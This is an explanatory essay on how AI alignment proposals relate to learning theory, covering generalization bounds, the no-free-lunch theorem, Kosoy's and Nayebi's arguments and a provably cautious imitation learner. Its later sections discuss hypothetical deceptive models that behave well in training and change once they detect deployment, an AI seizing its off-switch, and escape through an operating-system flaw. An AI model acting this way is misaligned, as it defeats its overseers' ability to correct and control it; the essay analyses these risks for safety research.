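# How alignment research should relate to established machine learning theory

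## What learning theory claims and what a conflict with it is

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. An alignment proposal is a method for doing that, or a plan for one. Most current AI systems learn their behaviour from data, so most alignment proposals include claims about learning, such as that a system will learn human preferences from ratings or will keep behaving well in situations its training never included. Learning theory is the mathematics of when an algorithm can learn from data, how fast, and with how much computation. It includes statistical learning theory, the main focus of this section, and theories of learners that get their data one item at a time and of agents that act for reward (reinforcement learning).

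Some alignment proposals need a learner to do something that no theorem guarantees, or that some theorem appears to rule out. Some researchers would reject such a proposal, others would tolerate the mismatch until the theory is further developed, and others see it as a reason to revise the theory. They disagree partly because people use "conflicts with learning theory" to describe several different situations, which are hard to tell apart without looking at a specific theorem.

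### A learner and its guarantee

The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) uses the example of a newcomer to a Pacific island who wants to predict from a papaya's colour and softness whether it will be tasty. She buys some papayas and tastes them. Her training data are the colour and softness of each papaya, together with her verdict on its taste. A hypothesis is a rule that takes colour and softness and returns "tasty" or "not tasty". The hypothesis class is the set of rules she is willing to consider, for instance every rule of the form "tasty if the colour lies between these two shades and the softness between these two values". The learner is the procedure that uses the data to choose a rule.

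A rule has two error rates. Its training error is the share of the tasted papayas that it misclassifies. Its true error is the probability that it misclassifies a new papaya from the same source. The newcomer can compute the training error, but she wants a low true error.

A rule can have zero training error and still have a high true error, which is called overfitting. One such rule calls a papaya tasty if it exactly matches one she has already found tasty, and not tasty otherwise. On an island where half the papayas are tasty and no two are exactly alike, this rule's true error is one half, no better than flipping a coin. If she restricts herself in advance to the between-two-values rules, she can't choose the memorizing rule. Such a restriction is one form of inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis to another that fits the data equally well.

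A generalization bound is a proved upper limit on the gap between training error and true error. The simplest useful one is for a finite class H, with |H| rules in it, under two assumptions. The training examples must be independent draws from the same distribution as the later cases, and some rule in the class must make no errors at all. (The name for this second assumption is realizability.) Suppose the learner picks a rule that fits all its training data. Then its true error is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the number of examples m satisfies

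m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

In the name "probably approximately correct" learning, "probably" refers to δ, the chance of an unlucky sample, and "approximately" refers to ε, the error that remains even with a lucky one.

The proof is short. A rule is bad if its true error is above ε. A bad rule gets any one random example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it gets all m right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that at least one of them fits all the data is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this bound to be at most δ and solving for m gives the formula. The proof assumes nothing about papayas or how the learner searches the class, so the result is very general. It is also pessimistic, because the proof adds up the bad rules' chances of fitting the data as if no two of them could fit the same sample.

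### One billion parameters

The bound also applies to a neural network that gives yes-or-no answers. The network's hypothesis class is the set of rules it can produce under different settings of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. With one billion parameters at 16 bits each, a setting takes 16 billion bits, so there are at most 2^(16 billion) rules. The natural logarithm of that is 16 billion × 0.693, or about 11.1 billion. Dividing by ε = 0.01 gives a bound of about 1.1 trillion labelled examples. Even with δ at one in a million, the confidence term adds only about 1,400 examples.

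Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David offer this count, based on what a computer can store, as a rough estimate and call it the "discretization trick". They also give a version that doesn't assume realizability, in which the learner only has to come within ε of the best rule in the class. That version requires 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε² examples, or around 220 trillion for the same network.

1.1 trillion examples are sufficient, but the network may need fewer. This particular guarantee does not cover a network trained on one billion examples, and the theorem does not imply that such a network will do well or badly.

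A sufficient number of examples can also be far more than the learner needs. Consider the class of rules "yes if the input is below t", where t is a single 64-bit number. With ε and δ both at 0.01, the finite-class bound is about 4,900 examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David also analyse this class directly, and their proof gives a bound of 530. It uses the fact that the inputs lie in order along a line, so the learner goes wrong only if no example lands close to the true threshold on one side or the other. Both bounds hold for the same learner on the same data, and they differ only because the second proof uses more of the problem's structure.

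Another way to reduce the number of examples needed is to stop treating every rule in the class alike. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) relies on a bound that assigns each rule a weight before the data arrive and uses the weight of the learned rule in place of the size of the class. In the proof above, this means giving each rule its own share of the allowed failure probability δ, with larger shares for rules with short descriptions. If the billion-parameter network fitted all its data and then compressed to 100 million bits (a figure invented for illustration), about 7 billion examples would be enough for the same ε. The compressed size isn't known until training is over, but bounds of this family have given informative guarantees for some very large networks where older bounds were vacuous, meaning true but too weak to be useful.

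### What it takes to prove failure

Showing that a learner will fail requires a lower bound on the number of examples it needs. The usual one relies on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure of richness equal to the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Suppose the class can do this for some set of 2m inputs, and the learner sees only m examples from the set. The labels it has seen then carry no information about the others, because some rule in the class fits them along with any labeling of the rest. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that for any learner in this position there is a distribution of examples on which some rule in the class is perfect, but the learner has at least a one-in-seven chance of an error of 1/8 or more.

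So this proves that the learner fails on some distribution, but the data in practice may look nothing like that distribution. Applying the result also requires finding the VC dimension. For the billion-parameter network, it can't exceed 16 billion, since a finite class can't label more than log₂|H| inputs in every way, but it could be much smaller. The threshold rules, for example, have a VC dimension of 1, however many of them there are.

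"The network has too little data" could therefore mean that the data fall short of an upper bound, so there is no guarantee of success, or that they fall short of a lower bound, so the learner would fail on some possible source of data. In either case, predicting that this network will fail on this task requires a further claim about the task.

### The assumptions that disputes turn on

The papaya theorem leans on conditions that alignment proposals often strain. Five of them come up again and again.

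- Training and use share one distribution. A difference between the situations in training and those in use is a distribution shift, and under such a shift the finite-class bound simply doesn't apply. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from Britain's AI Security Institute, treats alignment failures largely as failures of learning. Its leading example is a model that does well on its training objective and then acts unsafely in a different setting.
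- Realizability. Two papayas of the same colour and softness may taste different, and then no rule is perfect. For classification this is a manageable problem, because the theory can compare the learner with the best rule available. For agents in a world more complicated than any of their hypotheses, the theory is much thinner.
- Worst case against average case. This comes in twice. The finite-class bound holds for every distribution, so it is a worst-case result about sources of data. But ε is an average over inputs. An error rate of 1% over a million requests is ten thousand errors, and the theorem is silent about which ones. For a spam filter that's probably fine. AISI's agenda points out that average-case arguments give little assurance where an attacker can push a model into rare, unsafe states.
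- Reversibility. A bad papaya costs one bad mouthful, and the newcomer can try again. Theories of agents usually assume something similar, whereas real environments contain traps, irreversible transitions after which good outcomes are out of reach.
- Unlimited computation. The finite-class bound counts examples and ignores the work of finding a rule that fits them. A class can be easy to learn in the first sense while the search takes longer than anyone has.

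An argument from theory can go wrong on any of these, in the proposal's favour or against it. A guarantee for a single distribution can make a proposal look better supported than it is, and a worst-case impossibility result can lead people to reject one that would have worked on every task they care about.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem comes up more than any other in these arguments, often in a garbled form. In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer showed that no learner does better than any other on unseen cases when every possible world gets the same weight. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives an example in which someone gets a bowl of oatmeal on three successive mornings and guesses each time whether it will be tasty, based only on the previous mornings. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible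 methods of guessing. Each method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. The average error rate is therefore one half for every method, including one that looks for patterns and one that always guesses "tasty".

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use the same name for a result that involves no averaging. Every learner that sees examples of fewer than half the possible inputs does badly on some task that another learner performs perfectly. This is the lower bound described earlier, applied to the class of all possible rules.

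People have taken the averaged theorem to mean that no learning algorithm is better justified than another. Wolpert's own view is fairly close to this. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) imagines two scientists who choose among the same learning algorithms in different ways, one of them by cross-validation (trying each algorithm on data held back from its training). He concludes that there is no a priori basis for preferring one scientist's hypothesis to the other's. If scientists in general favour cross-validation, that preference must correspond to some assumption about which worlds are likely.

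Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that giving every world equal weight is itself a strong assumption. Under it, an unseen case is equally likely to have either label, however many cases the learner has seen. This amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, so it is unsurprising that all learners then perform equally well. In his earlier work, Wolpert argued that an algorithm's user must show that the world suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert must justify the equal weights, and they seem right. But Wolpert is still right on the narrower point that preferring one learner over another depends on some assumption about the world, which mathematics alone doesn't supply.

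As for the world we actually have, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, checked whether real data resemble the data that the averaged theorem assumes. Uniformly random data almost never compress. The chance that a random string of bits has a description even 20 bits shorter than itself is at most about one in half a million. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets, and for most of the tables and for the standard image collections they tried, the result was far shorter than random labels would allow. They also took tables about things like online clicks and airline delays, rearranged them as images, and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. Even there, where the data had no spatial structure, generalization bounds based on compression accounted for most of the networks' performance.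 So real problems seem to share a good deal of structure, and a learner that prefers simple rules can exploit it across very different fields. (That future problems will share it too is an inductive guess, so none of this touches Wolpert's point about a priori reasoning.)

Without the equal weights, the theorem still implies that no learner can succeed on every task from data alone. Each learner needs an inductive bias and will do badly on some tasks that suit a different bias. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard algorithms are better described as taking two inputs, the data and a hypothesis class that the user chooses. Theory can then justify the algorithm relative to the class. For example, it can show that picking the rule with the fewest training errors is better than picking the one with the most, and the theorem does not contradict this.

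The theorem is also less relevant to unsafe behaviour after deployment than it might seem. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish tasks that a learner can't learn from odd or hostile inputs on which a trained model fails. An AI system that behaves well in testing but badly in use is failing in the second way, which needs a separate explanation.

### Four things that people call a conflict

In the strict sense, a proposal conflicts with learning theory if it contradicts a theorem whose assumptions hold. For example, a plan might require a reward model (a network that predicts human ratings) to learn any possible pattern of human approval from a fixed number of ratings, with no assumption about what people approve of. The no-free-lunch theorem in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook rules this out, however well the model is engineered. The plan has to give up part of the goal or add an assumption.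 Human approval is presumably far from arbitrary, so an assumption is usually available, and such direct contradictions are probably rare among serious proposals.

Much more often, a proposal needs a guarantee that the theory does not supply. The billion-parameter network with a billion examples is one such case. An example from alignment is a plan to let an AI system make decisions in which one mistake could be a disaster, relying on continued training during use. UK AISI notes that such training gives only an average-case bound on regret (the reward lost compared with the best policy for the actual environment), so single errors can still occur. AISI also describes a similar gap in debate, a family of methods in which AI systems argue and a judge decides. Some of the proofs there cover all but a small fraction ε of cases, and proofs about the equilibrium of the debate game hold only if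 training gets close enough to that equilibrium. A proposal may still work well without the guarantee. How worrying the gap is depends on how much harm an error would do and what other evidence there is.

People also apply theorems outside their range. For example, a critic might object to a plan for a single general model to learn human preferences in every area of life, because no learner beats guessing on average over all possible worlds. That theorem assumes that labels have no pattern, but human preferences do. The critic may still have a point, because an impossibility result can sometimes hold without one of its original assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald mention that the averaged theorem also holds for some unequal weightings of worlds, as long as these keep a certain symmetry. Anyone who dismisses a theorem because one assumption fails should therefore check whether a weaker assumption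 would give the same result. Researchers also sometimes disagree about whether a result applies, as with the claim that nobody can infer an agent's values from its behaviour alone.

Finally, a proposal may conflict with an informal expectation that was never a theorem. The usual example is "big models overfit". An engineer relies on it when rejecting a reward model that has more parameters than there are human ratings to train it on. The expectation has respectable sources. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, describe an "accepted statistical wisdom" that a model's complexity must be traded off against its fit to the data, and Wilson quotes a well-known textbook's warning that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly". But the finite-class bound doesn't imply this. For a very large class, it guarantees good generalization only with more examples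 than anyone has, and it doesn't imply that a model trained on fewer will generalize poorly. Wilson also argues that the number of parameters is a poor proxy for a model's complexity. Such an expectation can still be useful as a summary of experience, but new experience can overturn it without any theorem being wrong.

These situations call for different amounts of deference, which is one reason why rejecting, tolerating and revising are better seen as responses to a particular conflict than as camps. Kosoy (2023) responds differently to different conflicts in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a research programme that aims at a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. She wants a theory that lets one prove that an AI design is aligned, or at least state a well-supported conjecture that it is, and she is wary of designs that rest on a sequence of heuristic steps. Yet she starts from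 AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, and keeps it as a useful toy model even though no computer could run it. AIXI can't satisfy the usual regret bounds because some of the environments it considers contain traps. Kosoy blames the way those guarantees are defined and looks for better ones.

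## The case for rejecting proposals that theory does not support

Kosoy is wary of heuristic designs because she thinks every alignment proposal needs a theoretical argument that it works before anyone trusts it. She would accept conjectures in place of a proof if they are of the kind that cryptographers rely on, such as the conjecture that some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. She has nothing against experiments, but she objects to trusting a method just because it has worked so far.

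### Moving the doubt onto assumptions

A typical theorem in cryptography has the form "if this function is hard to reverse, then this protocol is secure". It covers every attacker that fits the model, including those using tricks nobody has thought of yet. Someone who doubts the protocol then has to check whether the function is hard to reverse and whether the real system matches the model. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives an example where the second check fails because someone uses their birthday as a password. Kosoy expects the corresponding checks for an AI system to be laborious and to draw on fields such as physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology. But a theorem's assumptions can at least be checked, whereas a heuristic step may rely on one that nobody wrote down.

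Proofs have a real advantage over heuristic arguments, but it's easy to overrate. A plan with ten independent heuristic steps, each 90% likely to hold, has about a 35% chance that all of them do. A proof that rests on ten independent assumptions, each also 90% likely to hold, guarantees its conclusion with only the same 35% probability. The proof helps if it needs fewer assumptions than the steps it replaces, or if its assumptions are easier to test. In cryptography, many protocols rely on the same few assumptions, which experts have been trying to break for decades. Alignment research doesn't yet have a comparable set of assumptions.

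### Extrapolating from tests

Tests give data about systems that exist, while the alignment proposals that worry Kosoy most concern systems that nobody has built. She argues that without a theory it is very hard to know whether results will carry over to new domains, larger scales, or different architectures and algorithms. She thinks theory and experiment together can extrapolate well, even where the theory alone can't predict any numbers. (She also has a more modest reason for wanting theory. People who know what heat, work and entropy are think better about engines, even when they aren't calculating anything.)

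In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy applied the argument to large language models. These learn largely by imitating human writing, and she accepts that this might turn out well. But she wants AI systems that can defend people against dangerous AI, and such systems would need to model the world and plan better than any human. Those abilities are far outside the data the models learned from. Nobody can yet describe the class of hypotheses that deep networks learn on real problems, so nobody can work out whether their good behaviour would continue that far outside the data. She contrasts deep networks with support vector machines, an older learning algorithm whose theory she regards as basically solved.

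The argument is weaker when developers scale up in small steps, because a test on one model is decent evidence about a slightly larger successor. It is strongest when ability changes abruptly or the first failure is irreversible, because developers then cannot collect the data that would have warned them.

### The dilemma about agency

Kosoy also argues that any fundamental question about agency is relevant to alignment. She defines an agent as a system that builds sophisticated models of the world and uses them to plan towards goals. She reasons that if people don't understand some aspect of agency, any AI they design will either lack it or have it without anyone understanding why or how. In the first case, the AI is probably too weak to protect humanity. In the second, it is probably misaligned, because alignment is a small target and designers who fail to account for a significant phenomenon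 are likely to miss that target.

An AI can have an aspect of agency in part, or only in combination with people who supply the rest, so it may not fit neatly into either "has it" or "lacks it". One example is a system that plans a week ahead and leaves longer plans to its operators.

In the Petillo interview, Kosoy gives some support to the claim that an AI without a given aspect of agency would be too weak. Kosoy points out that an algorithm that does nothing is perfectly safe, so safety alone can't be the goal. If someone can build a dangerous superintelligent AI, other people need an AI strong enough to stop it. This is a fair argument that a protective AI needs good models of the world and long-term plans, but it doesn't establish that the AI needs every aspect of agency. For example, one open problem in Kosoy's agenda is how an agent can value things it never observes directly, such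 as the number of people who suffer from malaria. An AI that found and repaired weaknesses in computer systems might protect people even if it couldn't do this. Governments might also stop dangerous systems from appearing. Kosoy replies that policy only delays such systems, and that people would still need to use the time to work on theory.

The claim that an AI with a poorly understood ability is probably misaligned depends on human values being a tiny part of the space of possible values. Kosoy says they are, because they are the product of evolutionary accidents on one planet. But this makes misalignment probable only if training is about equally likely to produce any values in that space. The averaged no-free-lunch theorem reached its bleak conclusion through a similar assumption, by weighting all possible worlds equally. Training on human writing and human ratings is an attempt to make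 human values a more likely result. Kosoy agrees that human data helps, but worries that a complicated concept takes many examples to learn, and that nobody knows the conditions under which a learner will generalize it correctly. She also takes up alignment researcher Nate Soares's point that strong enough optimization tends to produce capable agents even by brute force, as evolution did, while nothing comparable pushes agents towards human values. These are good reasons for concern, but they return to the argument about extrapolation, so the dilemma adds less to that argument than it seems to.

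The dilemma is persuasive for abilities that a protective AI needs and that influence what it ends up pursuing, such as long-term planning and learning values. For other abilities, a gap in understanding is a reason to do research, but a fairly weak reason to reject a proposal.

Kosoy wrote in 2023 that most of the work on her agenda lay ahead, and she told Petillo that AI capable of threatening human existence was probably several decades away. If such AI is much closer than that, no proposal will meet her standard before people have to choose one. The standard would then not help them choose, although it could still be a good argument for delay.

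### Nayebi's stricter principle

Kosoy usually objects that a guarantee is missing, whereas Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, argues from obstacles he has proved. He holds that if something is inefficient even for ideally capable agents, people should avoid it in current practice, where agents malfunction, don't cooperate or aren't rational.

Nayebi starts from Robert Aumann's agreement theorem, which covers two rational agents who begin with the same beliefs (a common prior) and then receive different evidence. If each knows the other's conclusion, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, their conclusions must be the same. Nayebi lists three shortcomings of this as a model of humans and AI: it needs a common prior, treats humans as perfect users of probability theory, and ignores how long agreement takes.

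His own model has N agents, some of them human, and M tasks, each with D possible states. For each task in turn, the agents exchange messages until they have a common prior, then continue until they approximately agree. An AI counts as aligned with a person on a task if it agrees with that person's preferences for the task. He measures how much communication alignment requires by counting the messages.

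Nayebi's lower bound concerns agents with unlimited computing power. If the number of tasks or agents is large, no way of exchanging messages can always align them efficiently. His upper bound for the same agents grows in proportion to D, the number of possible states of a task, which is usually enormous. If describing a state takes 265 yes-or-no facts, D is already greater than 4.8 × 10^79, Nayebi's figure for the number of atoms in the observable universe. When agents have limited computing power and their messages are noisy, the resources needed grow exponentially with D. Nayebi also finds that limited agents can need more computational steps than there are atoms in the observable universe if they have to behave indistinguishably from unlimited ones on every task.

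The principle would rule out any plan to align one very general system with a great many people on everything it might do. It also counts against brain-computer interfaces as a complete solution to alignment. Nayebi points out that brain and machine might have to exchange too many bits to reach agreement, even over the fast link that some advocates hope would be enough. He advises developers to steer a general model through a smaller set of tasks where they can, to train it on human preferences early so that it starts close to a common prior, and to exploit any structure in the tasks.

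The lower bound is a worst-case result. It rules out a method that works efficiently for every large collection of tasks and agents, but a developer who picks the collection carefully may escape it. Nayebi observes that making a sandwich requires much less agreement than running a nuclear power plant. The proportional scaling with D is only an upper bound, so a cleverer procedure might need less. He also writes that agreement between limited agents can "currently" take an astronomical amount of time. His principle nevertheless treats both kinds of inefficiency as reasons for avoidance.

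### An imitation learner with a guarantee

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) is an example of a proposal whose designers insisted on a guarantee. An imitation learner tries to act as a human demonstrator would. Earlier theory assumed that the environment restarts, as if a driving agent got a new car after every crash. The learner in this paper gets no restarts, even in training. It also has no separate training phase, so it doesn't need the situations in training to resemble those in use.

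The learner works as follows.

1. It starts with a list of models of the demonstrator, which may be infinite. Each model gives probabilities for the demonstrator's next action after any history, and each has a prior weight. The weights add up to 1.
2. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the learner multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that action. It then rescales the weights so that they again add up to 1.
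3. It ranks the models by weight. A model counts as a top model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it. The designer chooses α, which is a very small number.
4. For each action, the learner finds the lowest probability that any top model gives it, and takes the action with that probability.
5. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, θ, the learner asks the demonstrator to act instead.

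Suppose the learner has two top models of a driver. At some moment, one gives 70% to braking and 30% to steering, and the other gives 50% to each. The learner brakes with probability 50%, steers with probability 30%, and asks for help with probability 20%. If one model were certain of braking and the other certain of steering, the learner would always ask for help.

As long as the true model of the demonstrator is among the top models, the learner can't choose an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. If the demonstrator would never take an action, the true model gives it probability zero, so the lowest probability among the top models is also zero. Cohen and his co-authors prove that the true model stays among the top models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight.

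A learner that always asked for help would be just as safe, so the designers also need a limit on queries. Writing θ_t for the probability of a query at time t, and |A| for the number of possible actions, they prove that

expected value of (θ_0³ + θ_1³ + θ_2³ + …) ≤ |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³

An infinite sum can stay below a fixed number only if its terms shrink towards zero, so queries become rarer but may never stop. For example, if θ_t fell like 1/√t, its cubes would have a finite sum, but the expected number of queries would grow without limit.

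The paper includes a simulation of a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and each client wants particular features with particular probabilities. A client quits if the recommendations no longer seem to match those probabilities. The learner has about half a million models of the agent, one of them correct. Over 20 runs of 32,768 time steps, the learner needed about 487 queries per run, and no client quit. A client asks for a recommendation in three of every eight steps, so the human handled only about 4% of the requests.

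The simulation used 531,441 models (3^12), 17 possible actions and an α of 10^−14. With these numbers, if all models start with equal weight, the theorems limit the probability that the true model drops out of the top models to about five in a billion, which is an excellent guarantee. They also limit the sum of cubed query probabilities to about 2 × 10^50, but this bound is vacuous for this run because the sum over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768 whatever the learner does. A smaller α makes the first result stronger but the second one weaker. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α unfortunate and don't know whether anyone can improve it.

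Another theorem bounds the probability of a bad event over a whole run, based on how probable the event would have been if the demonstrator had been in charge throughout. This bound also tightens very slowly, and with the same numbers it drops below 100% only for events that are practically impossible under the demonstrator. So the simulation did far better than the theorems guarantee, and the useful part of the theory here is the argument about the true model.

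All of this depends on realizability, which here means that the true demonstrator is on the learner's list. The list can be very long (every program that computes a policy in linear time, for instance, with shorter programs getting more weight), but Cohen and his co-authors concede that the assumption is infeasible in many real settings, since any computational model of a person will differ somewhat from the person. They consider it plausible that a close enough model would do, but they leave the proof to others. A designer also has to estimate w in order to choose α, and they have no general method for that. (Whether a faithful imitation of a human would itself be safe is a separate dispute.)

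### The forum exchange

Cohen announced the paper in a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The inner alignment problem is that training may produce a model with a different goal from the one the designers trained for. Such a model might predict the demonstrator perfectly until it had a chance to do harm. Cohen's learner should catch it at that point, because the true model's prediction would differ and the learner would therefore ask for help.

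Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected that this could take far too many queries. Suppose there are N models, one of them correct, and N dangerous decisions. On each decision, just one bad model disagrees with the correct one, and it is a different bad model each time. The learner can't tell which model is wrong, so it has to ask every time, and each query eliminates only one bad model. The number of queries therefore grows like 1/w. Christiano guessed that w for a real person is below 2^(−10^14), which would require more queries than any human could answer.

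Cohen agreed that the number could be no better than 1/w in such a case and said that his own bound was worse. But he found the case unrealistic. He argued that early on, most wrong models would fail on ordinary observations, so each query would eliminate a large share of them. The learner would only later be left with models that predict well and err on purpose.

Kosoy sketched a calculation that makes this more precise for a demonstrator who never acts at random. Suppose harmful models have a combined prior weight of at most ε, and the correct model has a weight of at least δ. The learner can drop every model with a weight below δ at the start. It then asks for help only when the models that have fitted the data so far are split closely enough for the harmful ones to decide the outcome. At first, each query removes about half of the remaining weight, so after roughly log(1/ε) queries, about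 ε remains. Each query after that removes at least one model with a weight of δ or more, so there can be at most about ε/δ more queries. Christiano accepted this for such demonstrators, but thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ is 2^100 or more, which would still make the method hopeless. Kosoy was more optimistic that a better choice of prior would keep the ratio small. Neither could calculate the ratio, which depends on what the harmful models are like.

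Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers who introduced the term "inner alignment", raised a different problem. Cohen's learner gets its guarantee by keeping many models, tracking their weights, and acting only when the leading ones agree. Deep learning normally produces a single network. The correct model may be among the possible networks, but it can't block a harmful action if the learner never finds it. Kosoy suggested something like training several networks from different random starting points. Hubinger replied that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike, so their agreement is weak evidence. A consensus of 100 networks would also take about 100 times as much compute to train and run.

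Kosoy then proposed training one network to be a cautious predictor. It would practise in a huge variety of artificial environments, where it would be rewarded for accurate predictions, penalized for bad ones, and given zero reward for asking the user. Its designers could compare its performance in training with the theoretical optimum. Hubinger answered that a deceptive network could perform well throughout training and change its behaviour once it recognized that it was in use. Kosoy replied that if the real world were drawn from the same distribution as the artificial environments, the network could not tell use from training.

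Hubinger and Kosoy eventually agreed that the difficulty lay in realizability, which in this setting means that one can treat the real environment as such a draw. Hubinger accepted that Kosoy's argument worked under that assumption but seriously doubted that the assumption holds in practice, because any competitive system would have access to text from the real world and could learn from it which stage it was in. The exchange reduced a broad disagreement to one about a stated assumption, which is what Kosoy says theory should do. It also left deep learning without the guarantee, so anyone who applies her standard strictly would have to reject a proposal to imitate humans with a single deep network, even one that copied Cohen's rule of asking when unsure.

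### Posing the problem without the algorithm

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like learning algorithms, doubts that such guarantees can take the form Kosoy expects. Kosoy starts with a formal requirement that would make an AI safe if met, then looks for algorithms that provably come close to meeting it, usually by bounding their regret. One of her requirements is that the AI shouldn't make things worse, by the user's own values, than if the user had carried on alone. The requirement doesn't mention off-switches, but an AI that seized control of its off-switch would presumably score badly on it, so a proof that the AI scores well would rule out that behaviour and every other kind of harm.

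Byrnes finds this too easy. Whenever he thinks about an algorithm that could plausibly reach human-level intelligence, he concludes that it is really hard to prove that it would let people correct it or switch it off. He argues that if some kind of advanced AI goes wrong when its concepts change, unless its designers add a special feature to prevent this, then no general proof can show that this kind of AI performs well, because versions without the feature don't. Anyone writing a correct proof would have to discuss the feature, and therefore the problem. He expects proofs about human-level AI to be full of such discussions, whereas current proofs about regret contain none.

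Kosoy replied with the comparison to cryptography, where a proof of security doesn't list the ways an attacker might try to break the protocol. She added that such proofs would be hard to find for AI and would still rest on assumptions that nobody knows how to prove. She does use the strange failures that worry Byrnes to check whether she has assumed a problem away in her model.

Both could be right, since a requirement can be independent of the algorithm even when the proof that an algorithm meets it is not. Byrnes is mainly predicting how difficult those proofs will be. The cryptographic comparison also has a drawback, which he describes in his account of her work. Her guarantees cover only what the AI sends through its intended output channel, such as text on a screen. The theorem would not cover an AI that escaped through a flaw in the operating system, and the remedy she has suggested,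 running the AI under a form of encryption that permits computation on encrypted data, is extremely slow.

Byrnes also suspects that algorithms simple enough for this kind of theory won't reach human-level ability. In his view, an AI that invents new concepts has to choose which thoughts to pursue and learn from the results, which makes it an agent with goals even while it is only thinking. Kosoy agrees that an AI needs to do this and says she is trying to formalize the process. She denies that her theory requires AI systems to work by explicit probabilistic reasoning. She claims that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm, including the deep ones, must have regret that vanishes in the long run relative to some natural prior, and that for deep learning nobody can yet describe the prior or how fast the regret vanishes. Even if she is right, a developer deciding about a deep learning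 system today can't use such a bound, because without knowing the speed they can't tell how many mistakes the system will make before its regret becomes small.

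## The case for tolerating conflict with theory

A developer who can't use a theoretical bound still has to choose among proposals. Some researchers hold that a mismatch with theory should then count for very little, because the theory doesn't yet describe the systems people are building. On this view, experiments should decide which proposals to pursue, and theorists can catch up later.

The best argument for this view is that a missing guarantee is very weak evidence against a proposal. Nobody has a useful guarantee that any large language model will behave well, so good proposals for these models lack one just as bad proposals do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of current proposals would work, that 99% of those lack a guarantee, and that all the proposals that would fail lack one too. Learning that a proposal has no guarantee should then lower its estimated chance of working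 only from 20% to 19.8%. Rejecting proposals for lacking a guarantee would also have meant rejecting most of deep learning, since the available bounds for large networks were vacuous for years.

This argument doesn't support a proposal that contradicts a theorem whose assumptions hold. It also doesn't reduce the 80% chance of failure, so a developer who can't risk failure still needs positive evidence. Tolerating conflict with theory is reasonable only if experiments can supply that evidence.

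### What Shah and Demski wanted from theory

In 2021, the alignment researchers Rohin Shah and Abram Demski discussed what learning theory is good for in the comments under Demski's post *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*. In the post, which is mostly about terminology, Demski compares two ways of dividing up the alignment problem. The first is to ask what objective a trained model pursues internally, and whether it matches the objective its designers trained for. Shah doubted that real networks contain such a neat internal objective. He preferred the second, which is to ask how to get good behaviour from a model in training situations, and then how to make sure it behaves acceptably in all others.

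Shah's approach makes alignment largely a question of generalization, which is the subject of learning theory. But Shah said in a talk that he didn't expect formal learning theory to be relevant, and Demski called this his biggest disagreement with Shah. Shah replied that existing theory doesn't seem aimed at explaining why neural networks generalize when they have enough parameters to memorize randomly labelled data. The same network generalizes when trained on real labels but not on random ones, so any explanation must include some assumption about the real world, and theorists seemed to Shah reluctant to make one.

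Demski answered that infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision that Kosoy helped develop, does make such an assumption, which is that hypotheses describing only part of the world are often good enough to act on. Shah asked whether this excludes anything, since perhaps every world has some partial description. Demski gave the counterexample of a world that computes what the learner expects and then does the opposite.

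Demski also complained that older learning theory had failed to supply "what we need to slot into a working alignment argument". He thought this mattered more than whether anyone could fully explain the success of large networks.

Shah and Demski each conceded some points. Shah said he was pretty convinced that the assumption was reasonable, and he restated it as the claim that some partial model describes the real world well enough to prove a non-vacuous regret bound. He said he was objecting only to theories of why neural networks generalize. He still saw little progress in the current work, but agreed that infra-Bayesianism might eventually help. Demski agreed that Shah had been quite reasonable to give up on the older theory, and declined to argue that a system based on infra-Bayesianism could compete with neural networks.

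A theory could meet Demski's demand and fail Shah's, or the reverse. The imitation learner of Cohen and his co-authors comes with a theorem that someone could use in an alignment argument, but the theorem doesn't explain why deep networks generalize. A bound on a network's average error might explain that without ruling out a rare disaster. Demski's demand seems better for deciding whether a theory should influence the choice of proposal. But if the proposal is to align a deep network, a usable step has to include some fact about what deep networks learn, so the theory would also have to meet most of Shah's demand.

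### Gaps in the theory of training

UK AISI's agenda illustrates how many such facts are missing. Training usually computes each update from a small random batch of examples, and nobody has established whether the resulting noise helps the network explore or is just a by-product of saving computation. Theorists also can't fully explain why some batch sizes and learning rates (the size of each update) work better than others, or why rescaling the signals inside a network helps so much. Simple formulas relate a model's error to its size and to the computation spent on training, but no one can explain mechanistically where the exponents come from. Two training runs with the same architecture can even produce qualitatively different solutions, one that memorizes and one that generalizes.

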